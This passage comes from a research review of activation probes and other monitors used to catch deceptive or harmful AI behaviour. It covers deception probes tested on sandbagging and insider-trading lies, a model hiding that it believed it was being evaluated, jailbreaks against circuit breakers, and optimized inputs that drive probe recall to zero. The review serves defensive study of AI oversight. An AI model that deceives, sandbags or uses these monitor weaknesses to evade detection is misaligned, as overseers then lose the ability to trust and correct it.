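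No one has to label examples of harm, so the descriptions can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the training rewards only the reconstruction, so it does not directly require a description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

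These tools also take far more compute to run than a linear probe because they generate text with a full language model. The Decoder notes that they read only one layer at a time. The weapons probe reads every layer and adds a single weighted sum per token.

Lindsey's caution about reliability applies to detecting misaligned reasoning that does not appear in a model's text. The weapons probe has the different, narrower task of detecting help with one kind of misuse, and Anthropic already relies on it to decide which exchanges to send to the text classifier.

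## Deception probes moved to new scenarios

A deception probe uses a model's activations to detect when the model knows or intends something other than what it writes. This is harder than detecting dangerous content with a weapons probe, because a careful reader could usually find dangerous content in the text, but a good lie reads just like an honest answer. Researchers have few examples of models deceiving unprompted, so they mostly train deception probes on lies they asked models to tell.

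Deception probes often do well on lies like those in their training data but do little better than chance on others. In many of these failures, a new probe trained on the same model's activations in the new scenario separates lies from honest answers very well.

### Instructed lies and strategic deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. A model that is merely mistaken does not meet this definition. They contrast an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the opossum.

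The dangerous cases are closer to the poker player. A model might, for example, do badly on a safety test on purpose so that its developers release it, and tests of its behavior could miss this.

Most training examples are role-play. In one, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A model playing a role can say false things without trying to deceive anyone, so a probe trained on these examples may learn to recognize acting. The probe might still work on real deception, but checking this requires examples that researchers trust to be real deception.

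Many researchers settle for a broader target, lying, which means stating something the model believes to be false. To identify a lie, they need to know what the model believes at that moment. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case it was not lying when it said so.

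### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how well a probe trained on role-play detects deception in other scenarios. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a dataset of simple scenes in which the model has an opportunity to lie. Dropping the ambiguous answers left 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. The probe was a logistic regression on activations from layer 15, averaged over the model's answer.

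The deception probe was tested on three other scenarios. In the first, the model plays a trader who has to report whether it used inside information. In the second, the model has already hidden its use of inside information and has to confirm that it used none. In the third, the model is instructed to do badly on some tasks, which is called sandbagging, and to perform normally on others.

| AUROC | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the scenario itself |
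|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars conclude that the activations contained the necessary information and that the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction. Both columns come from linear probes on the same layer. The second probe could reach 0.869 only if some direction in that layer separated honest from deceptive answers in the sandbagging scenario.

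This reasoning is sound, but the information need not be about deception. An honest trading report mentions the tip and a deceptive one leaves it out, so a probe trained on these reports could do well by detecting talk of tips. The second column shows that something in the activations distinguishes the two groups in each scenario, but it may be something different each time.

### Searching for components that transfer

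To look for something shared, Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and described each answer by its coordinates along them. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The calculation ignores the labels, so a component may reflect tone, topic or anything else that differs between texts. The scenario-trained probes in the table also used only these 100 coordinates.

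Suppose there are two components. The first is high when an answer mentions sick leave, which in the role-play data happened to accompany lying. The second is high when an answer denies something and low when it gives specific details. Lies in the role-play data have coordinates (3, 1) and honest answers (−3, −1). The first component separates them more widely, so fitting gives it more weight:

score = 3 × first + second

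| Answer | Coordinates | Score with both | Score with the second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, lie | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| Role-play, honest | (−3, −1) | −10 | −1 |
| New scenario, lie | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| New scenario, honest | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |

When the probe uses both components, it ranks the new lie below the new honest answer. Dropping the first component corrects the order, and the weight on the second component still comes entirely from role-play.

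Yoo and Skapars searched for the components worth keeping in each scenario:

1. Start with no components.
2. Add each of the unused components in turn, fit a probe on the role-play data, and measure its AUROC on labeled examples from the new scenario.
3. Keep the component that helped most.
4. Repeat until no component improves the AUROC by more than 0.001.

They ran the search on four fifths of the new scenario's examples and tested the result on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. On average, the search kept 15 components for the trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of the scenario-trained probes. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components instead gave much worse results on both.

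This is better evidence of shared structure than the scenario-trained probes provide, because the weights were fitted to role-play alone. But the search needs labeled examples of a kind of deception to choose the components, so it can't build a probe for an unknown kind. Anyone who had those labels could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a method without the labels might achieve.

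The selected components also differed between scenarios. In searches on each full dataset, only five components appeared in more than one selection, and the two insider-trading scenarios had none in common. Several sets of components may work about equally well, so the scenarios could still share a common core. Still, the search found a different transferable subspace for each scenario, which is a weaker result than finding one subspace for deception in general.

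### Choosing components without labels

Two shortcuts for choosing components failed. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave about the same results as the original probe. Keeping those that a scenario-trained probe weighted most heavily, which again requires labels, worked on the trading report but did worse than chance on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, judge each component. The model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and a 3 to one that contrasted medical leave with project updates. No component got more than 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that got a 6 in two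 separate runs.

Restricting a role-play probe to these components raised its AUROC on the trading report from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The confirmation scenario was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

The gain on the trading report is large for a method that uses no labels from the new scenario, but it is one success, on one model with 8 billion parameters and one small training set. The judge rated the medical-leave component poorly, although the search had selected it for two scenarios. Either the component is useful and the judge underrated it, or the search selected it by chance.

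All three test scenarios are also artificial. Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading scenario has the model play a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and the sandbagging instructions come from the prompt. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one kind of staged deception to others.

### Lies that please the user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer among more kinds of truth and lying, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fictional stories, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

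The same probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two other kinds of lying. To test one of these, sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its own answer to the expert's.

In the other test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements instead of true ones. Ying and colleagues count the *true* statements as lies because they mislead the user. Under this labeling, a probe that tracked truth would score near 0 and one that tracked broken expectations would score near 1. A result near 0.5 means that the probes did neither consistently. Whether a true statement can be a lie is debatable, and someone who only wants to catch false statements need not count this result as a failure.

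A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that training on one kind of statement often finds a mixture of them. This matches what Yoo and Skapars found and has the same practical limit, since the joint probe was trained on labeled examples of every kind of lie in the test.

To explain which probes transfer, they compared directions in a way that accounts for how much the activations vary:

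similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which shows how much each component varies and which components vary together. If a is (1, 1) and b is (1, −1), their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the first component has a variance of 99, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, the similarity is (99 − 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.98, because the probes' weights differ only on the second component, which hardly varies.

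This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising given that the similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. The similarity can't be used to predict performance on a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

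Turning a base language model into a chat assistant, the version developers deploy, seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Truth or obedience

Some deception probes seem to track whether the model is following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models role-playing people with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual role as an assistant.

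On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.941 on a test where every lie followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one. A probe could therefore tell lies from true answers by the prompt alone. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the persona prompt, the role-play probe's AUROC fell to 0.819. The AUROCs of two other probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and from 0.901 to 0.328.

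Another test examined whether the probes could distinguish lying from disobeying an instruction. The prompt specified an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The role-play probe scored 0.393, and most of the others scored below 0.2. Lying often coincided with rule-breaking in their training data, and the probes had apparently learned to detect some of both.

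Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions whose prompts required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt, and at least 0.9 on all three models they tested. It also scored 1.0 on the obedience test, but they had designed the training data to achieve that. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

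A probe can pass tests for known shortcuts and still fail another test. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on obedience and two similar tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so it must have relied on some other shortcut.

### Perfect transfer across topics

A probe can also look better than it is when the test changes only the topic. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about geography, science or history, using 12 facts for each subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects.

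All the lies came from one prompt template that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detects the template would get a perfect score on every subject. The results by layer fit this explanation. Probes trained on geography and tested on science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest ones, where the model has processed little beyond the individual words. Nyoma acknowledges that the template may explain the transfer.

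Another experiment added a second template, in which the model has to bluff to win a game. To compare models with different internal dimensions, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations on 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. These scores are well above chance, so the original template can't fully explain the probes' performance. But they are well below 1.0, and both templates contain an instruction to say something false.

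Prompt length may also have helped the probes, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the tests across model families with a single template. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The cause of the drop is unclear because the padding changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly.

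### Training on text the model did not write

Researchers also train many deception probes on answers that the monitored model didn't write. They insert a statement as if it were the model's reply, because this is quick and gives them full control over the wording. Once deployed, the probe has to classify text that the model writes itself.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combined a pasted statement with a prompt to be honest or deceptive. They left out the activations of the last five tokens so that the probe had to learn from the prompt's effect rather than the statement's truth. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers. The table gives the AUROC on five of these datasets, for the standard prompt and for the best of a set of prompts that each describe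 a particular kind of deception.

| Behavior in the test | Standard prompt | Best specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself when told to convince the user | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sticking to a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Probe transfer was almost perfect for explicitly instructed lies and absent for lies told under pressure. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and told the truth about a fault. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. If so, this is the same confusion of honesty with obedience.

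The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend building a probe for each kind of deception an organization is worried about. The right-hand column overstates the benefit, because they picked the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single prompt, which they chose on separate examples, raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. When they generated new test data for 16 named kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12.

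Probes trained on each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Their training data had both the model's own writing and the same scenario as the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from pasted text and how much from the change of scenario.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar gap on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. A transferred logistic probe averaged 0.47 across four datasets, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on each dataset, although the probes trained on each dataset had the advantage of reading activations after a follow-up question about deception. On lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge, the transferred probe scored below 0.15 because it ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. More complex probes did no better on average.

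How well a probe works on new kinds of examples depends on what it has to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by other models. On kinds of conversation absent from training, probes for high-stakes situations had an AUROC of 0.98, probes for harmful replies 0.86, and probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction 0.80. Within any one kind, about ten examples were enough for half of the possible improvement. Checkervarty did not test deception, but the results above suggest that deception probes, like instruction-following probes, need examples of many kinds more than they need many examples of any one kind.

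### Models trained to lie

A model trained to keep a secret, with no instruction to lie in the prompt, is the closest available substitute for one that deceives on its own. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 such models in *Did you lie?* (2026). One believes that its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

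They tested a well-known probe design from Apollo Research, trained on statements that follow a prompt to be honest or deceptive. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers it passes, fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The failure therefore came partly from the threshold, which they had set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and partly from the probe ranking deceptive answers above honest ones less reliably.

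This probe also did poorly when a model that had not been trained to lie was given the same secret about the user's gender in its prompt. The kind of lie was therefore already a problem, and training may not explain the probe's failure. A second probe reads the model's activation at its answer when it is asked whether it lied. It did well on the prompted version, but its median balanced accuracy fell to 0.65 on the trained models, which suggests that training a model to lie can add a separate difficulty.

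Cooney and colleagues also fixed an error in the published code for setting the Apollo probe's threshold. The original study had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. After the fix, it caught 73.2%.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favors it because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief. All four detectors in the study were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Nobody has yet shown this for lies a model learned in training.

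## Why the defenses hold in some cases and fail in others

The seven cases failed for different reasons, so a remedy that worked in one may do nothing in another. The mechanisms in the last column of this table are mostly inferences, because few of the studies changed one thing at a time.

| Case | Built on | What changed | Headline result | Likeliest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, single prompts | Harmful answers to short requests | New attacks | ASR of 3.8% in the original tests on Llama-3-8B; 13% to 98% against an adaptive attacker, depending on the judge | Disruption carries over to answers similar to the training set |
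| Circuit breakers, conversations | Single exchanges | Harm that builds up over several turns | ASR of 54%, against 64% without the defense | Context changed the activations, and the training answers were too narrow |
| Latent adversarial training | Perturbed activations around known harmful requests | New kinds of prompt | At least one of five attacks worked on 94% of requests | Real prompts fell outside the trained region |
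| Harmfulness probes | One harmful and one harmless dataset | Other datasets | Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench | The probes learned phrasing and trigger words |
| Google's cyber-misuse probes | Short prompts | Prompts of about 900,000 tokens | 99% of attacks missed with averaging, 3% with rolling windows | Averaging diluted the attack |
| Anthropic's weapons-misuse probes | Labeled exchanges about weapons | Paid red-teamers who could adapt | One high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts | Familiar subject matter and a second detector with different errors |
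| Deception probes | Role-played lies | Other kinds of deception | AUROC of 0.61 to 0.87 | The probes learned features specific to role-play |

### Checking that there is still a signal

A probe may fail on new inputs because their activations no longer contain the information it needs. To check this, researchers can train a new probe on labeled examples of the new inputs and test it on held-out ones. If the new probe does well, something in the activations still separates the two classes, and the old probe used the wrong direction or threshold. The probes that Yoo and Skapars retrained on each new kind of deception scored 0.87 to 0.95.

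If the new probe fails too, the signal may be absent at that layer and token, or a linear probe may be too simple to find it. A probe also can't recover information missing from the prompt, which may include the person's role and permission. *The Entanglement Wall* points out that the same technical material can serve an attack or an authorized investigation, depending on these two facts.

Retraining a probe can't by itself show why the old one failed. The new probe would succeed whether the old one had relied on phrasing, been applied to activations that a conversation had changed, or been trained without some kind of example. The new probe may also have learned a new shortcut. The more specific tests change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

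### Something that accompanied harm

A defense that has learned to detect a feature that often accompanies harm, rather than harm itself, will miss harmful inputs that lack the feature and flag harmless inputs that have it. Researchers can identify this problem by varying either the harm or the feature while holding the other constant. Wang and colleagues removed the harm from prompts but kept the phrasing, and found that the probes still flagged most of them.

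Comparing a probe with text-only classifiers is a weaker check, but easy to run. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran it on 15 open models with 38 detectors that use activations, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Their 2,248 test prompts had misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a respectable justification, and others were harmless requests with alarming words.

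On ordinary held-out prompts, all the activation detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The table gives medians on the reworded prompts for detectors trained on 2,000 examples of each class (except Llama Guard 3, a ready-made classifier). Each detector's threshold let it flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about one in twenty.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
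|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | | | 32% |

Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It far outperformed Llama Guard 3 on persuasion-style jailbreaks in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. But in this retest, Llama Guard 3 beat the published version of Latent Guard on all 15 models, so the earlier comparison on Qwen2 was a poor guide to other prompts and models.

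The linear probe did far better than Latent Guard, but no better than a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarize a text's meaning. On these prompts, most of what the probe detected was available from the text.

The companion can also be the model's own decision to refuse. Harm and refusal usually occur together, so a probe can learn to predict refusals and look like a harm detector. It would then fail exactly when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. Mishra and colleagues tested for this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. For two models A and B, they computed

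Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the probability that A's detector scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered. If both detectors only measured how harmful a prompt looks, they would rank the prompts identically. The prompts that A refused are the ones that B answered, so a π_A of 0.7 would mean a π_B of 0.3, and Π would be 0. If each detector follows its own model and both values are 0.7, Π is 0.4.

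Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 when it read the end of the user's message and 0.23 when it read the last position before the reply. It also caught more of the harmful reworded prompts at the later position (44%). Across the 38 detectors, only those that tracked their own model's decision clearly outperformed that model's refusals.

Part of that advantage came from a crude test for refusal, which searched each reply for stock phrases. The researchers checked 135 replies that this test had counted as answers to harmful prompts and found that only 13 gave harmful help.

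Shortcuts don't explain every failure. When Fomin removed the dataset-specific features, the classifier's average performance barely changed, but its AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

### Context that changed the representation

Researchers can test for this cause by keeping a text fixed and varying what comes before it, as *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* does with finished harmful answers. If the probe's classification changes, it is still hard to tell whether the context changed the representation of harm itself or only a correlated feature that the probe already relied on.

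Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in a model's activations that separated true from false answers to science questions with no preceding text. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers. The direction then scored false answers as true, and a direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The simplest explanation is that the direction had tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

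That is why the direction in their main experiments also had to fit opposite-day examples. It still reversed in role-play conversations, and when two AI characters argued about whether they were conscious, it switched back and forth as the speakers alternated.

The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as truth could be read from the activations, and persisted in later layers, so reading a different layer would not have avoided them. If harmfulness behaves the same way, training a probe on some conversations may not make it reliable in others, because its fixed weights cannot match a direction that keeps changing.

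### Token scores combined badly

If aggregation is at fault, changing only the rule that combines the token scores should catch the missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues made this comparison on long prompts. Probes trained with the attention rule missed 88% of long attacks when tested with the same rule, but none when tested with the maximum rule.

The maximum rule also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, so part of the change came from flagging more prompts of any kind. But a detector that flagged 44% of prompts at random would have missed 56% of the attacks. The token scores must have contained useful information that the attention average obscured. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers chose the best of 100 training runs separately for each rule.

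The same switch reduced the probe's miss rate on multi-turn attacks from 36% to 3%, but the probe then flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. That is better than random flagging, but much less useful than the result on long prompts. Unless a test like this includes harmless inputs of the same form, a lower threshold for flagging will look like a better way of combining scores.

### A threshold set on different inputs

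Tehabsim and colleagues test for a misplaced threshold by keeping the detector fixed and comparing its false positive rate on new harmless inputs with the intended rate. If the false positive rate has changed but AUROC has not, a new threshold should restore most of the lost performance.

Sadhu and colleagues found this pattern when they moved a detector of rule-following between 20 subject areas. AUROC was at least 0.79 for all 380 ordered pairs of areas, and its average was almost as high as within a single area. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one area gave a median rate of 7% in the others, which many operators could accept. But in the worst 5% of cases the rate was at least 26%, and an operator who had checked only a few areas could easily have missed this.

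In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. Even in a test this small, chance would produce a rate that high only about 0.2% of the time if nothing had changed between calibration and testing. This estimate allows for uncertainty in the threshold.

Latent Guard's failure, by contrast, was partly in how it ranked requests. Mishra and colleagues tested it on harmful and harmless requests written in the same jailbreak style, and added the share of harmful requests it missed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. Latent Guard's total was between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model, compared with 1.0 for a coin flip and 0.50 for Llama Guard 3. A different threshold for Latent Guard would mainly have traded one kind of error for the other.

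### Regions that training did not cover

A defense can also fail because its training included nothing like the new inputs. Researchers can test for this by adding examples of those inputs to the training data and checking whether the defense fails on them less often. Circuit breakers improved in this way when researchers added answers from multi-turn attacks, and adversarial training on varied prompts improved on LAT. But more training on harmful examples can also make a model refuse everything, so the test has to include harmless requests.

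A defense can fail on new inputs because its training data left out some kinds of harm, or because some other feature usually accompanied harm in that data and the defense learned to detect that feature instead. These causes are hard to tell apart because more varied training examples can fix both, but false alarms help to separate them. Missing examples mainly cause a defense to miss harm, while relying on an accompanying feature also causes it to flag harmless inputs that contain that feature. The harmfulness probes made both mistakes, and so did circuit breakers, which refused harmless requests with alarming words. Their training data probably had both flaws.

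### What the remedies fixed

Varied training data helped with the widest range of failures. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class could handle requests with persuasive justifications, which still caused errors in text classifiers trained on the same prompts. The probe's AUROC on those requests was 0.11 higher than that of the comparable sentence-embedding classifier, and it had a clear advantage on all 15 models.

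But the extra data shifted false alarms from one kind of harmless request to another. Much of the harmless training data consisted of requests that sound alarming, and the probe became good at passing those. With its threshold set on these alarming-sounding requests, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in a jailbreak style, although the models refused only 4% of them.

David and Fomin improved probes' ranking of messages without new training data by asking the model to classify each message before the probe read the model's activations. In 110 of 120 comparisons, this also helped probes that combine many tokens. On Gemma, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 for probes trained on some sources of malicious prompts and tested on another. The method doesn't recalibrate the probe, so an operator still has to find a suitable threshold.

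Reading the response gives a detector harmful content that a disguised prompt may not reveal. Cunningham and colleagues found fewer high-risk attacks per attempt after they gave a text classifier the response together with the prompt, but the evidence for this one change is thin. They found two such attacks in 226,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 4.2 on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time. Reading the response also does not solve the problem of context, because the activations that looked harmless in long conversations belonged to the response.

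Anthropic's probe also worked best when it read every layer. Latent Guard reads every layer too, but it averages over them and did poorly, so adding layers isn't enough if the detector can't learn how much weight to give each one. When Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard's comparison to one layer at a time, they found no layer that was both independent of the model's decision to refuse and better at detecting harm than the refusals were.

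Better aggregation solved most of the problem of length, but Google's selected probe still missed 42% of reworded attacks.

A second classifier helps when it catches inputs that the first detector misses. In Anthropic's offline tests, the probe combined with a text classifier could be more robust than that text classifier alone, while using a hundredth of the compute. However, a determined attacker will try to find inputs that fool both.

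Leong (2026) found, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, that the text classifier Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 harmful inputs optimized to make a different text classifier score them as safe. In another experiment, an attacker with full access to two versions of one text classifier got both to score the text as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. Two versions of one model are easier to fool together than two different models, so the second result probably overstates the danger for a system like Anthropic's.

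### Why ordinary tests say little about targeted inputs

An attacker can keep trying until something works. Suppose a probe misses 1% of the ways to phrase a harmful request. It catches 99% of requests under ordinary shift, but someone who tries 300 independent phrasings gets at least one past it with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Feedback makes the search much more efficient. A linear probe's score changes fastest when the activation moves along the probe's weight vector, w. A move of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by only 1/√n as much, where n is the number of dimensions, or about 1/72 as much with 5,120 dimensions. A shift too small to matter in a random direction can therefore defeat the probe when someone chooses its direction. The factor of 72 is only illustrative, since ordinary shifts are not in random directions and people who change text can't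 produce every possible activation.

*Latent Safety Probes* also reports targeted tests on the probes that synonyms had barely affected. A limited search with full access to the model lowered AUROC by 7.2 points, and a stronger search, tested on only one scenario, lowered it by 50.6. Even a targeted test can make a probe look more robust than it is if the search is weak.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked most plain harmful prompts but no adapted ones, which all scored far below its threshold. The threshold was −5.2 and the highest score among the 300 adapted prompts was −10.5, so lowering the threshold by five points would still have caught none of them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026), inputs optimized against a harmfulness probe cut its recall from 100% to 0%, though some probe designs held up better.

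### Noticing a shift after deployment

Operators usually learn the correct labels for new traffic late or not at all, so a detector can get worse without anyone noticing. Leong tested whether its scores alone could give a warning. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_earlier(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the earlier scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, the difference at that point is 0.3, so D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using streams without any shift.

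Leong ran 800 simulations with four safety classifiers. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs failed because of false alarms, not because the monitor missed the shift. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average.

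These results measure changes in scores rather than losses in accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would also have set off the alarm. The four classifiers were separate models that read text, but the monitor needs only a stream of scores, so an operator could run it on a probe too.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic increased false alarms. Leong tested only one classifier on a mixture of sources, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Its alarm threshold would need recalibrating on representative traffic.

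Targeted inputs caused the opposite problem. Leong used 22 inputs optimized to make one classifier score harmful text as safe, and that classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. This is expected because a successful attack produces the same low scores as harmless text. The monitor on Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

Rare attacks are also hard to detect. In simulations, this monitor reliably detected the new inputs only once they made up about a fifth of the traffic. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts to do so. Misuse probably makes up much less than 4% of the traffic on most services.

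Leong also tested an automatic correction that gives more weight to old labeled examples resembling the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, it failed silently, giving every example the same weight. Compressing the classifiers' internal vectors to 32 numbers helped on one kind of shift. For Llama Guard, the system's set of plausible labels then included the correct one in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target.

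*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes another option, a monitor that measures how far each input's activations lie from those of known inputs and also runs statistical tests on the stream of decisions. But unfamiliar activations don't necessarily lead to errors. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for radio signals, an activation monitor flagged 59% of inputs from an unfamiliar setting in which accuracy had barely changed.

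Operators therefore still need labeled samples of new traffic. Random samples are practical for measuring false alarms, since nearly all traffic is harmless, but they contain too few attacks to measure how many the defense misses. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample needs a million requests to contain about 100 attacks. Operators have to use recorded attacks or hire red-teamers to write new ones, and these attacks may not resemble future ones.
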